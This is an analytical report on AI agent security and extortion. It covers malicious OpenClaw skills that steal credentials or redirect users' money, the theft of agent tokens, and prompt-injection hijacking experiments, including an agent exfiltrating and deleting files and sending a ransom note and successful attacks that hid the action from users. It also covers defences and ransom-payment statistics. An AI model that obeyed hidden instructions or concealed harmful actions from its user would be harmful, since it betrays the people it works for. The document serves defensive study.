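Many of the early skills on the ClawHub marketplace were malicious. The security company Koi Security checked all 2,857 and found 341 malicious ones (about 12%), of which 335 seemed to come from a single campaign, according to SC Media's *OpenClaw agents targeted with 341 malicious ClawHub skills*. Another researcher, Paul McCarty, counted 386 in early February, and one attacker's skills had nearly 7,000 downloads before McCarty contacted OpenClaw.

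The attackers in the main campaign used ordinary malware and did not need to take over the agent. Their skills' instructions called for installing another program first. This program copied passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets or recorded keystrokes. More than a hundred of these skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, presumably because people who install such tools have cryptocurrency to steal. A few other skills came closer to attacking the agent itself, including one that offered weather forecasts and copied the credentials in OpenClaw's settings file.

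ClawHub began scanning skills for malware, but between February and May 2026 Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the scans had not blocked. Two stole data from Macs, and one hid the same kind of malware in a file too large for many scanners to check. The other two made money from the agents. One posed as a financial adviser and had the agent recommend banks and brokers through links that earned its author a commission. The other led agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet so the operator could buy a new token cheaply before its public launch.

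An attacker can also steal an agent's credentials without any malicious add-on. On 13 February 2026, malware on one person's computer copied the files in which OpenClaw keeps its access token, a private key, and its instructions and memory. Paubox's *First infostealer malware caught stealing OpenClaw AI agent credentials* identifies the malware as a variant of Vidar, a program criminals use to steal passwords and other data. Hudson Rock, which discovered the theft, found that the malware took OpenClaw's folder through a broad routine that collected sensitive file types and folders with certain names, not through a module written for OpenClaw. Hudson Rock expects criminals to write malware specifically for agents' files soon.

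The Hacker News (2026) explains that the thief could have used the stolen token to connect to the agent remotely if the owner had left its network port open to the internet. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attack methods, warned in its investigation of OpenClaw that attackers who steal stored credentials can take over the agent completely and have it run powerful tools. Hudson Rock did not report that the thief in this case did any of this or used the files.

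None of these accounts of OpenClaw mentions a ransom demand. OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Skills Turn OpenClaw Into Malware Delivery Platform* (2026) links the malicious skills to extortion, but only in an AI-generated explanation of why the event counts as an incident. The explanation names no victim or sum and is weak evidence that anyone demanded money.

The thieves probably had easier ways to make money than ransom. They could empty a cryptocurrency wallet at once or sell a stolen password, while a ransom demand would mean writing to thousands of people and persuading each to pay a modest amount. The memory files are the most likely material for extortion because they can contain private messages and a record of the user's daily activities. Someone whose agent had handled a divorce or an illness might pay to keep those files private, even after replacing every key.

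### Has anyone paid to get an agent back?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported paying to regain control of a hijacked agent. In the nearest case, which Unit 42 investigated, an attacker took over a company's access to AI models during a ransomware attack. According to Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, the attacker used several AI agents to get into the company's network, find passwords in its code and take control of its main administrator accounts. This took less than ten hours, and Unit 42 thinks human attackers would have needed about two weeks. The attacker then used stolen cloud keys to run further steps of the attack on the company's own AI service, at the company's expense, which hid the activity among normal traffic.

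Unit 42 learned about the attacker's tools during negotiations, but it has not disclosed what he demanded, what he offered in return or whether the company paid. He is unlikely to have been selling back the AI service, since the company could cancel the stolen keys. But he had also left several hidden ways back into the network and had his agents write an 80-page audit of the weaknesses they had used, and either could have been part of the bargaining.

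Ransoms paid only to regain control of a hijacked agent are probably rare, because the owner can usually take it back without the attacker's help. In encryption extortion, the attacker holds a key that the victim cannot recreate. With a hijacked agent, the owner or vendor still runs the server and can issue new tokens, so the victim may only need to shut the agent down, find out how the attacker got in, and start again from a clean copy. A demand would also alert the victim, so an attacker who is using the agent to send himself refunds, or running his own work on the victim's AI account, earns more by keeping quiet.

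Some payments could also have stayed hidden. Companies seldom announce that they have paid, and Klue has not confirmed a rival criminal group's claim that it did. If Larkfield paid to keep its customers' addresses off the internet, its insurer would probably record the case as data theft, whether the thief had used the agent or a stolen password. Larkfield itself might not know that the thief had used the agent, because the database would log the theft as the agent's normal work.

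It is quite plausible that some victims have secretly paid ransoms over data that attackers took through an agent. Secret payments to regain control of the agent itself are less likely, because security companies are quick to publish anything new. Hudson Rock reported the theft of one person's OpenClaw files, and Sysdig published its account of JADEPUFFER within about a week of the attack. A company paying to recover its own agent would be bigger news, although firms that negotiate for victims are usually bound by confidentiality.

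An attacker could give the owner a reason to pay for control by destroying what the owner needs to start again. JADEPUFFER's agent did this to ordinary applications when it encrypted their settings and deleted the settings' history. The same method would work on an agent's instructions and memory, and a company that had spent a year correcting its agent's mistakes might have no other copy of either.

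## Experiments on how easily agents are hijacked

Researchers have studied prompt injection in controlled tests, although it played no part in the token thefts at Salesloft, Context.ai and Klue. In a typical test, they place malicious instructions in something an agent reads while working on an ordinary task, and record how often the agent carries them out. This percentage, the attack success rate, depends heavily on who writes the instructions, how many tries they get and what counts as success.

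### The US government's test, January 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking. The tests, described in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, used AgentDojo, a test bed from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messages and banking. An attack succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's task.

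The strongest attack included with AgentDojo worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then wrote new attacks for the model being tested. They developed these on some of the office tasks and tried them on others, where the strongest worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although CAISI had not designed them for those. The model was the same throughout, so the 11% rate was low mostly because the attacks were old. Any rate measured with a fixed, published attack is probably too low for the same reason.

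CAISI also compared five malicious tasks, one of which was a complete extortion. The agent had to email the user's five largest files to an outsider, delete the originals and the sent message, and then send the user a ransom demand. The average success rate for the five tasks was 57%, but the rate for this one was low, probably because it took several steps. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program worked much more often. An extortionist might prefer that anyway, since a program on the victim's computer can steal or encrypt files without further help from the agent.

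### Gray Swan's public competitions

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests AI models for weaknesses, ran a public competition in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or 3.4%, succeeded. An attempt succeeded if the agent broke one of its rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. Contestants got every model to break a rule in every scenario.

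The paper's headline rate of 12.7% is higher because it counts successes per user session, and a session could include several attempts. The rate was 27.1% in sessions where contestants hid instructions in outside data, compared with 5.7% when they wrote to the agent directly.

Gray Swan's next competition, in late 2025, limited attackers to instructions hidden in outside material such as emails, web pages and code. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

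An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user in its final message. An extortionist needs concealment only until he has the data, because his demand will reveal the attack. The rate of harmful actions, hidden or not, was about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 1% and 3% for the more robust models.

In other ways the contestants had an easier task than a criminal would. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to trigger. They faced no filters, because Gray Swan asked developers to switch them off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn with the agent.

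After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. An attacker with a method that works on a strong model may therefore not need to know which model Larkfield's agent uses.

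Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds of the competition between January and August 2026. The latest successor, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, opened on 20 October with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Reflection AI entered its own model and helped pay for the prizes, but its November report gives no results from this contest.

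### Rates that developers report

Developers also test their models before release and publish the results in documents called system cards. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI reported that 2.87% of attacks hidden in outside content succeeded against GPT-6 Sol, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. When the user tried to override the model's instructions directly, 0.01% of attacks succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the corresponding success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol in August as 3.77% and about 0.05%. If OpenAI used the same tests both times, the success rate for hidden instructions fell by about a quarter in two months. These rates describe OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a real breach.

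Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. It also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. VentureBeat reported a 31% hijacking rate for Anthropic's browser agent with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, before the agent's safeguards engaged.

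Google has published less that outsiders can use. VentureBeat compared three large developers and found that only Anthropic gave success rates for repeated attempts. The best public evidence on Google's progress comes from Gray Swan's reruns, in which the same collection of attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the later Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 4 may be much harder to attack. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon.

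Each company chooses its own attacks and scenarios, so OpenAI's 2.87% and Anthropic's 31% do not show which company's agents are safer.

### A low rate over many tries

Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per try, an attacker who makes 100 tries succeeds at least once about 63% of the time.

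| Success rate per try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's competition) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol, hidden instructions) | 25% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gray Swan's competition) | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Repeated tries at hijacking an agent are not independent. If they were, these figures would imply that even the most robust agent would eventually fail, since emails cost almost nothing to send. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every try had had an independent 57% chance of success, the odds against 25 failures in a row would have been more than a billion to one. The average would be 80% if, for example, four of the attacks always worked eventually and the fifth never did.

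The results for Claude Opus 4.5 show the same thing. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on it over 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had carried an independent 0.5% chance of success and contestants had spread their attempts evenly, about seven scenarios would have had no successful attack. The actual number was 24. An agent's resistance depends on the task, and an attacker who keeps trying a task where the agent is strong may never succeed.

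Many attempts are also the same attack in different words. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology with two automated attack tools. The researchers retrained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks from the first tool and another copy on 4,282 from the second. New attacks then hijacked the first copy in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks and the second in up to 11. The researchers think the larger collection contained many rewordings of a few tricks.

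Contestants saw the agent's responses and adjusted their next attempts, which can raise the success rate over time. Someone attacking Larkfield would get some of the same feedback, because its agent answers customers' emails.

Attackers can be much less successful when the agent doesn't reply to them. Fernando Irarrázaval, a software developer, invited the public to email an assistant running on OpenClaw and Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. The assistant had instructions not to reply. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports more than 6,000 emails from over 2,000 people and no leak. The tries were not independent, because the assistant read emails in batches and became more suspicious of a whole batch when the first few were obvious attacks. Irarrázaval then changed the set-up so that it read each email separately.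 If all the tries had been independent, zero successes in 6,000 would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence.

An extortionist can also send one email to each of many companies. The expected number of hijacks is then the number of emails times the average success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. At a 0.5% success rate, emailing 10,000 companies would hijack 50 agents on average. If all the companies used the same vendor's agent, the attempts would tend to succeed or fail together, and he might hijack thousands of agents or none.

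### What the defences achieved and cost

A filter examines incoming text, or the agent's planned actions, and blocks what looks like an attack. In early 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with and without such safeguards. When the agent operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded about 18% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was nearly 80%. Safeguards lowered the chance over 200 attempts, but it was still above 50%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

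Filters can also discard useful material. Zorz gives the example of PromptGuard, a detection tool that throws out the whole of a suspicious email, so the agent may fail at the user's task as well as the attacker's. A customer-service agent would then leave some genuine complaints unanswered.

Another approach is to make the agent treat what it reads as information and take instructions only from its user. The simplest way is to give it a written rule. Reflection AI added a few sentences stating this rule to the standing instructions of 11 models, and ran one fixed attack on each model 949 times in one set of tasks and 560 times in another. The rule had the largest effect on the most vulnerable models. In the first set, the attack's success rate fell from 43.4% to 1.1% for Inkling 1T, from 32.5% to 5.2% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and from 3.1% to 0.3% for Reflection AI's own model, Beam.

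The rule did little harm to usefulness. In the first set, Beam completed 86.6% of ordinary tasks with the rule and 87.6% without it. Across all 11 models, the change ranged from a loss of about five points to a gain of nearly seven, and in the smaller set a single task accounts for 1.7 points. However, the experiment used the same attack with and without the rule, whereas a criminal would write a new one to get around it, as CAISI's specialists did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

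Beam did less well against Gray Swan's automated attacker, which adapts its attacks. Few individual tries worked, but with up to 200 tries per scenario, the attacker found a working attack in most scenarios.

Developers can also train a model to give priority to instructions from more trusted sources. After OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Mini this way, its score for following the right instructions when the developer's and user's conflicted rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Its score on a test of graduate-level science stayed at 0.83, but its win rate against an older model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

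Zorz describes research that trained agents to check, before each action, whether it serves the user's request. Standard attacks then worked less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who kept rewriting their instructions for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The training did not make the agents less useful, and one of the trained models completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62% before.

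The strictest form of separation is built into the software around the model. Larkfield's vendor could write that software so that an email about an order triggers only a lookup of that sender's order. Nothing in the email could then make the agent export the whole database. Dziemian and colleagues recommend such designs but did not test any. An agent restricted in this way can no longer handle requests that the vendor did not foresee.

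None of these experiments measured human approval, in which a person must agree before the agent acts. The late-2025 competition suggests that approval works only if the manager sees the action itself, such as the recipient and contents of an email. The successful attacks left no sign in the agent's final message, so a manager who read only that message would have approved them. A manager might also stop reading carefully after the first hundred requests, so it would make sense for Larkfield to require approval only for rare actions such as bulk exports.

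### From a hijack to a ransom

The contestants attacked agents for prizes offered by Gray Swan. They could try hundreds of times without risk of arrest, and they could not steal a token instead. Their success rates therefore show that hijacking is possible but are weak evidence of how often criminals will choose it. A single theft from a vendor such as Salesloft can expose hundreds of companies, so criminals who want data in bulk will probably prefer stealing tokens to prompt injection as long as vendors store tokens where thieves can reach them. Prompt injection could become their first choice against a company whose vendors guard their tokens well.

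The tests also do not measure what a hijack is worth. In the late-2025 competition, getting an agent to mark an important email as read counted as a success, just as getting it to insert a backdoor into a program did. PromptArmor is more relevant to extortion because the outcomes it tests include data theft and ransomware. But a successful theft in a simulated company cannot show whether a real company would pay to keep its files private.

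An attacker can cause losses without hijacking anything. Irarrázaval's assistant ran up more than $500 in model costs reading the flood of emails. The flood also led Google to suspend the assistant's email account, which took three days to restore. Larkfield would lose its customer mailbox in a similar flood. An extortionist could offer to stop the emails, much as criminals have long demanded money to stop flooding websites with traffic.

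## Records and surveys of who pays

Nobody has a complete record of ransom payments, because victims seldom announce them and the criminals' own claims are unreliable. Researchers report a payment rate, which is the share of victims in a set of cases who pay. These rates vary widely, mostly because researchers count different victims. In 2026, a negotiating firm reported a rate of 19% among its own clients in one quarter, while a survey found 48% among organizations whose data the attackers had encrypted. The figures also cover extortion by any route, so a payment over data stolen through an agent would appear as an ordinary case of data theft.

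### The clients of negotiating firms

Coveware's payment rate is the share of its own clients who pay. *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), from Veeam, the backup-software company that owns Coveware, describes the data as casework, not a representative sample. The data leave out victims who restored their files or paid without outside help.

In the first quarter of 2019, 85% of Coveware's clients paid, according to Reed (2023). The rate was 76% for all of 2019 and 41% by 2022. HIPAA Regulatory Alert's *Ransom Demands Decrease and More Companies Refuse to Pay* (2024) gives 29% for the last quarter of 2023. From the start of 2024 to the middle of 2025 the rate ranged from 25% to 36%, and in the second quarter of 2026 it was 19%, the lowest on record. It rose slightly in the third quarter, when nearly 80% of cases ended without a payment, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom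 Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

The quarterly changes are based on few cases. Coveware publishes the percentage of its cases in each industry, and the smallest totals that fit those percentages are 111 cases in the last quarter of 2025, 85 in the first quarter of 2026 and 99 in the second. If the payment rate covers roughly the same cases, the drop from 23% to 19% in early 2026 was from about 20 paying clients to about 19. With 99 cases, a 19% result is consistent with a true rate of about 13% to 28%. The small rise in the third quarter therefore means very little, and Coveware also treats it as normal variation.

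The fall from 85% is much too large to be chance. Coveware credits better backups and a growing reluctance to pay for promises that victims cannot check. A change in its clients may explain part of the fall. In 2019, a company that had already decided to pay had more reason to hire a specialist who could deal with the criminals than one that had decided to refuse. Coveware also advises clients to start from the position that they will not pay, so its rate partly measures how many clients follow its advice.

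According to Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025), 19% of the firm's clients who faced data theft alone paid in the third quarter of 2025. About 25% paid in the next quarter, and 15% in the second quarter of 2026. Payment rates for data theft and encryption differ little, although Coveware regularly describes data theft as the weaker way to extract money. In the last quarter of 2025, the rate for data theft alone was higher than the overall rate of about 20%. About 68% of that quarter's cases involved encryption, so if all the others were data theft alone, only about 18% of the clients with encrypted files paid. The data theft rate is based on perhaps nine payments, too few to show that data theft had really become more likely than encryption to lead to payment.

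GuidePoint Security, another firm that negotiates for victims, had similar results in 2026. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that six of the 29 clients it negotiated for in the third quarter paid (just under 21%), compared with nine of 18 a year earlier. GuidePoint warns that its cases tend to be severe, which makes victims more likely to consider paying, and that many of its clients have insurance. Its payment rate and Coveware's are therefore probably higher than the rate among all victims.

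### Average and median payments

The average payment and the median payment (the middle one when payments are listed by size) can move in opposite directions, as Coveware's figures for the last six quarters show.

| Quarter | Share of clients who paid | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 26% | $1,130,000 | $400,000 |
| July–September 2025 | 23% | $377,000 | $140,000 |
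| October–December 2025 | about 20% | $592,000 | $325,000 |
| January–March 2026 | 23% | $680,000 | $301,000 |
| April–June 2026 | 19% | $1,881,000 | $150,000 |
| July–September 2026 | just over 20% | $1,025,000 | $400,000 |

In the second quarter of 2026, the average payment nearly tripled while the median halved. If 19 clients paid and 16 of them paid $150,000 each, the other three would have had to pay about $11 million each for the average to reach $1.88 million. Coveware does not list individual payments, but it attributes the high average to a few very large ones, many of them from law firms. The Silent Ransom group had stolen the firms' client files, often by phoning staff and posing as the IT department, and threatened to publish them.

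Coveware gives different reasons for the high averages in other quarters. It attributed those of late 2025 to a few companies that could not restore their systems without the attacker's key. For the second quarter of 2025, Veeam pointed to large organizations that paid over stolen data alone. Coveware's general rule that data theft rarely brings large settlements therefore has important exceptions, such as the law firms. They mainly sell confidential advice, so they can lose clients if stolen data is published.

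How fast ransoms seem to be growing also depends on whether one uses the average or the median. Coveware's *Ransomware costs double in Q4 as Ryuk, Sodinokibi proliferate* (2020) reports an average of $84,116 and a median of $41,179 for the last quarter of 2019. By the second quarter of 2026, the average had grown 22-fold and the median less than fourfold. One quarter later, the average was up about twelvefold from 2019 and the median nearly tenfold. With about 20 payments a quarter, a few companies can change either figure substantially.

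### Claimed attacks and traced payments

Extortion groups name their victims and publish stolen files on leak sites. The number of victims named reached a record in the third quarter of 2026. The security company Check Point counted 2,830 victims of 117 groups, according to *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026). GuidePoint counted 2,760, up 75% in a year. The research firm Comparitech counted 2,627, according to *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026). The highest count is only about 8% above the lowest, which suggests that the three companies track much the same sites.

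They all depend on what the criminals choose to post. GuidePoint Security's *Q3 2025 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2025) states that the alleged victims have not validated its data. Some posts are also old. Check Point found that the group DeadLock had posted most of its victims in a single batch in July 2026, apparently from earlier cases. Criminals may also exaggerate, as the rival gang probably did when it listed 195 Klue customers.

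Groups also tend to remove victims who pay from their leak sites, or never list them, so the number of listed victims can grow simply because fewer pay. If 1,000 companies are attacked, the sites show 400 when 60% pay and 800 when only 20% pay. But this can explain very little of the increase over the past year. The payment rate Coveware reports fell from 23% to just over 20%, which would add about 4% to the listings, while GuidePoint's count rose 75%, so attacks probably did become more frequent.

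Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, divides the number of payments it finds by the number of attacks claimed on leak sites. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports payment rates of 78.9% for 2022, 72.2% for 2023, 63.8% for 2024 and 28.8% for 2025. The 2022 rate is almost twice Coveware's. One likely reason is that leak sites leave out many victims who paid. If 600 companies pay and only the 400 that refuse appear on leak sites, dividing payments by claims gives 150%.

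Claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025. If the Chainalysis payment rate is the number of payments divided by the number of claimed attacks, the number of payments fell by about a third that year. Fewer payments then account for about half of the rate's drop from 63.8% to 28.8%, and more claims, which criminals can inflate, for the other half. The 2025 rate is likely to rise as Chainalysis identifies more payments. It raised its 2024 total from $813 million to $892 million in this way, and a similar revision to the number of payments would bring the 2025 rate to about 32%. The 2025 total is $820 million and may eventually pass $900 million.

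American banks and other financial companies must report suspected ransom payments to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime office. FinCEN (2025) counted 4,194 incidents between 2022 and 2024, with more than $2.1 billion in payments, or about $500,000 per incident. These reports are useful for the amounts paid but can't be used to calculate a payment rate, because a bank has little reason to report a customer who refused to pay.

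### Surveys and police reports

Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) gives the highest payment rate of the latest figures. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 2,158 IT and security managers in 17 countries for Sophos, a security company. All worked for organizations that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Of the 1,214 organizations whose data the attackers had encrypted, 48% paid and got data back.

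The other organizations mostly stopped the attack before encryption and had little reason to pay. If none of them did, about 583 of all 2,158 victims (27%) paid. This rate, from the same survey answers, is much closer to the other figures.

Sophos' rate has also moved in the opposite direction from Coveware's. It rose from 26% in the 2020 survey to a peak of 56% in 2024 and has since fallen to 48%, while Coveware's has dropped by more than two-thirds since 2019. The Sophos survey leaves out companies with fewer than 100 or more than 5,000 employees, and it relies on managers to recall and admit a payment. But it includes companies that never called a negotiator, which Coveware's figures leave out. Victims as a whole therefore probably didn't become less willing to pay by nearly as much as Coveware's clients did.

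The median payment in the Sophos survey was $769,000, well above Coveware's. It was also above the median demand of $698,000, although the typical payer paid 90% of what the attacker asked. The median demand includes organizations that refused to pay, so those that paid had probably faced larger demands. The median payment was $50,000 for organizations with revenue under $50 million and $5.7 million for those with revenue above $5 billion.

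The survey provides little evidence about data theft alone, because only 2% of respondents, or about 43 organizations, had faced a ransom demand without encryption. Such cases make up a large part of Coveware's work, though. Some managers whose companies had data stolen but not encrypted may not have considered the incident ransomware, and so answered that they had not been hit.

Dutch researchers used police files, which included victims who had never hired a negotiator. The Record reports that they examined 382 attacks reported to the police and nearly 100 cases from a company that helps victims respond. Of 430 victims between 2019 and 2022, 28% had paid. Companies that paid may prefer not to tell the police, so the true rate may be higher. Even so, Coveware's yearly rates fell from 76% to 41% over the same period, so its early figures were probably well above the rate for victims generally.

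| Whose figures | Victims counted | Period | Share who paid | Size of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Its own clients | April–June 2026 | 19% | Median $150,000 |
| GuidePoint | 29 clients in negotiations | July–September 2026 | 21% | Average $321,000 |
| Chainalysis | Attacks claimed by criminals | 2025 | 29% | Median about $60,000 |
| Sophos | Surveyed organizations with encrypted data | Year to early 2026 | 48% | Median $769,000 |
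| Dutch researchers | Police reports and one responder's cases | 2019–2022 | 28% | Median €35,000 |

### Cl0p's mass thefts

The Cl0p group, which stole data through MOVEit in 2023, has run much the same operation at least six times. It obtains a previously unknown flaw in a program that many companies use to store or transfer files, copies data from as many of those companies as it can before anyone notices, and demands money from each one separately. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* estimates the results of the first five campaigns. The last column gives the number of payers implied by those estimates.

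| Software | Year | Organizations affected | Share who paid | Number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | 2021 | more than 100 | about 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | 100–150 | about 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit | 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | about 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo | 2024 | several hundred | none recorded | none recorded |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | 2025 | no estimate | very few | very few |

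The share of victims who paid fell steeply between GoAnywhere and MOVEit, but the number of payers probably rose. Part of the fall comes from how Coveware counted victims. Its MOVEit total includes organizations affected indirectly, such as those whose supplier used the program, and some of these may have received no demand. The MOVEit rate would be higher if it covered only the companies Cl0p contacted.

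The number of payers also fell after MOVEit. In the Cleo campaign, this may be because the stolen files were not very sensitive. That is a poor explanation for the Oracle campaign, because companies run their finances and operations on Oracle's E-Business Suite and the stolen data was often sensitive. Most Oracle victims also could not work out on their own what Cl0p had taken, which normally strengthens the attacker's position. Coveware nevertheless saw some of the lowest interest in negotiating of any Cl0p campaign. It concludes that companies have learned that paying does not remove their legal duty to report a breach and does not reliably keep the data private.

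This is the best evidence that victims' behaviour has changed, because the attacker and the method stayed the same and conditions were as favourable in 2025 as in 2021, but it is not a controlled test. Coveware knows only about payments by its own clients, and other victims may have paid without telling anyone. Even among clients, if Coveware had handled 30 Cleo victims, for example, and none had paid, the true payment rate could still be as high as about 10%. Cl0p's growing notoriety could also have put some victims off paying.

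In 2026 Cl0p attacked Windchill, PTC's software for managing product designs, which manufacturers use. By late September the group had named about 71 victims, and GuidePoint had not confirmed any payments. GuidePoint thinks the main reason is that Cl0p took engineering files, which put less regulatory pressure on a company than its customers' personal details would.

Other groups have had similar results with stolen logins and tokens. Coveware reports that most victims did not pay after the 2024 thefts from Snowflake accounts or the 2025 thefts from customer databases, which it largely attributes to ShinyHunters. But when victims do pay ShinyHunters, GuidePoint puts the average payment at about $600,000 in 2026.

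### Backups, insurance and stolen data in the Dutch cases

The Dutch researchers also tried to explain why some victims pay and others do not. In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues first estimated how each circumstance was related to whether a victim paid, and then how it was related to the amount among those who did. They estimated these separately because the same circumstance can matter for one and not the other.

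Backups had the strongest association with the decision to pay. University of Twente's *UT maps decision making processes of victims of ransomware* reports that victims with backups they could restore were up to 27.4 times less likely to pay than victims without them. This figure may be a ratio of odds, which is how results from statistical models of yes-or-no choices are usually expressed. Suppose 60% of companies without usable backups pay, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Dividing those odds by 27.4 gives a payment rate of about 5% for companies with usable backups. If the figure is a ratio of probabilities instead, their rate would be about 2%.

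Insured companies that paid a ransom paid €708,105 on average, compared with about €431,000 for all payers. Victims whose data had also been stolen paid more as well. Neither insurance nor data theft was clearly related to whether a company paid at all. Victims who worked with an outside response company were the most willing to pay.

These are associations, because the researchers could not assign backups or insurance to companies at random. A company with working backups may also have better security staff, who would limit the damage and make it easier to refuse payment regardless of backups. Attackers often try to delete backups, so the victims left without any may have faced more skilled criminals. The true effect of backups is probably large, because a company that can restore its files does not need the attacker's key, but it could be well below 27-fold.

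The result for insurance is harder to interpret because larger companies are more likely to have insurance and also receive larger demands. An attacker who finds the policy among the stolen files may raise the demand to match the coverage, or a company may bargain less hard when its insurer is paying. Cartwright, Cartwright and MacColl (2023) interviewed 65 specialists for *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* and found opinion divided on whether insured victims are more likely to pay.

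The link between paying and hiring a response company may arise because victims who already intend to pay have more reason to hire one. This is another reason to think that negotiators' clients pay more often than other victims.

The analysis of amounts also rests on few cases. If 28% of 430 victims paid, there were only about 120 payments. The median was only €35,000, so a few large payments must have raised the average to €431,000. All the cases are from 2022 or earlier, before the failures at Cleo and Oracle. Data theft may add less to a ransom now than it did then, except for victims such as the law firms.

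*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Houba, Meurs and colleagues, 2025) divides a negotiation into six stages and tests whether backups, insurance, response companies, data theft and negotiating style explain rising payments. It reports that the average payment has grown by almost 20,000% since 2018, and attributes the growth in ransomware to victims getting worse results in negotiations, not to new methods of attack. Coveware's figures show that a few large payments can greatly raise an average, so the growth for a typical victim was probably much smaller.

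### Which rates apply to agents

Like Cl0p, an attacker who steals tokens from an agent's vendor gets data from hundreds of companies through one supplier and must persuade each of them to pay. The payment rates after MOVEit and Cleo are therefore the best starting point for estimating how many victims pay after thefts like those at Salesloft and Klue. If the MOVEit rate of 2.5% applied to the 700 organizations potentially affected by the Drift thefts, about 17 of them would have paid. At the rate Coveware recorded after Cleo, none would have. No payments are publicly known, which is compatible with both rates because 17 companies could easily have paid in secret.

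Cl0p demanded money from the users of each program, not its vendor, so the Cl0p figures are weak evidence of what a software vendor would pay to protect its customers. Klue may have paid, but no source covers enough cases to give a payment rate for vendors.

If an attacker hijacks a single company's agent and copies its data, the closest figures are Coveware's payment rates of 15% to 25% for data theft alone. These should be treated as an upper limit for most companies, because they leave out victims who never contacted a negotiator. Larkfield, whose stolen records would mainly be addresses, furniture orders and complaints, would probably be less likely to pay than Coveware's typical client. A law firm whose agent reads privileged correspondence would be more likely to pay, and to pay far more.

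Sophos' 48% applies only when the attacker locks or destroys something the victim needs. Most of the agent thefts described so far did not do this, but JADEPUFFER's attack did. The Dutch result for backups matters most in attacks of this kind, including those on agents' memories and fine-tuned models, which companies may not think to back up.

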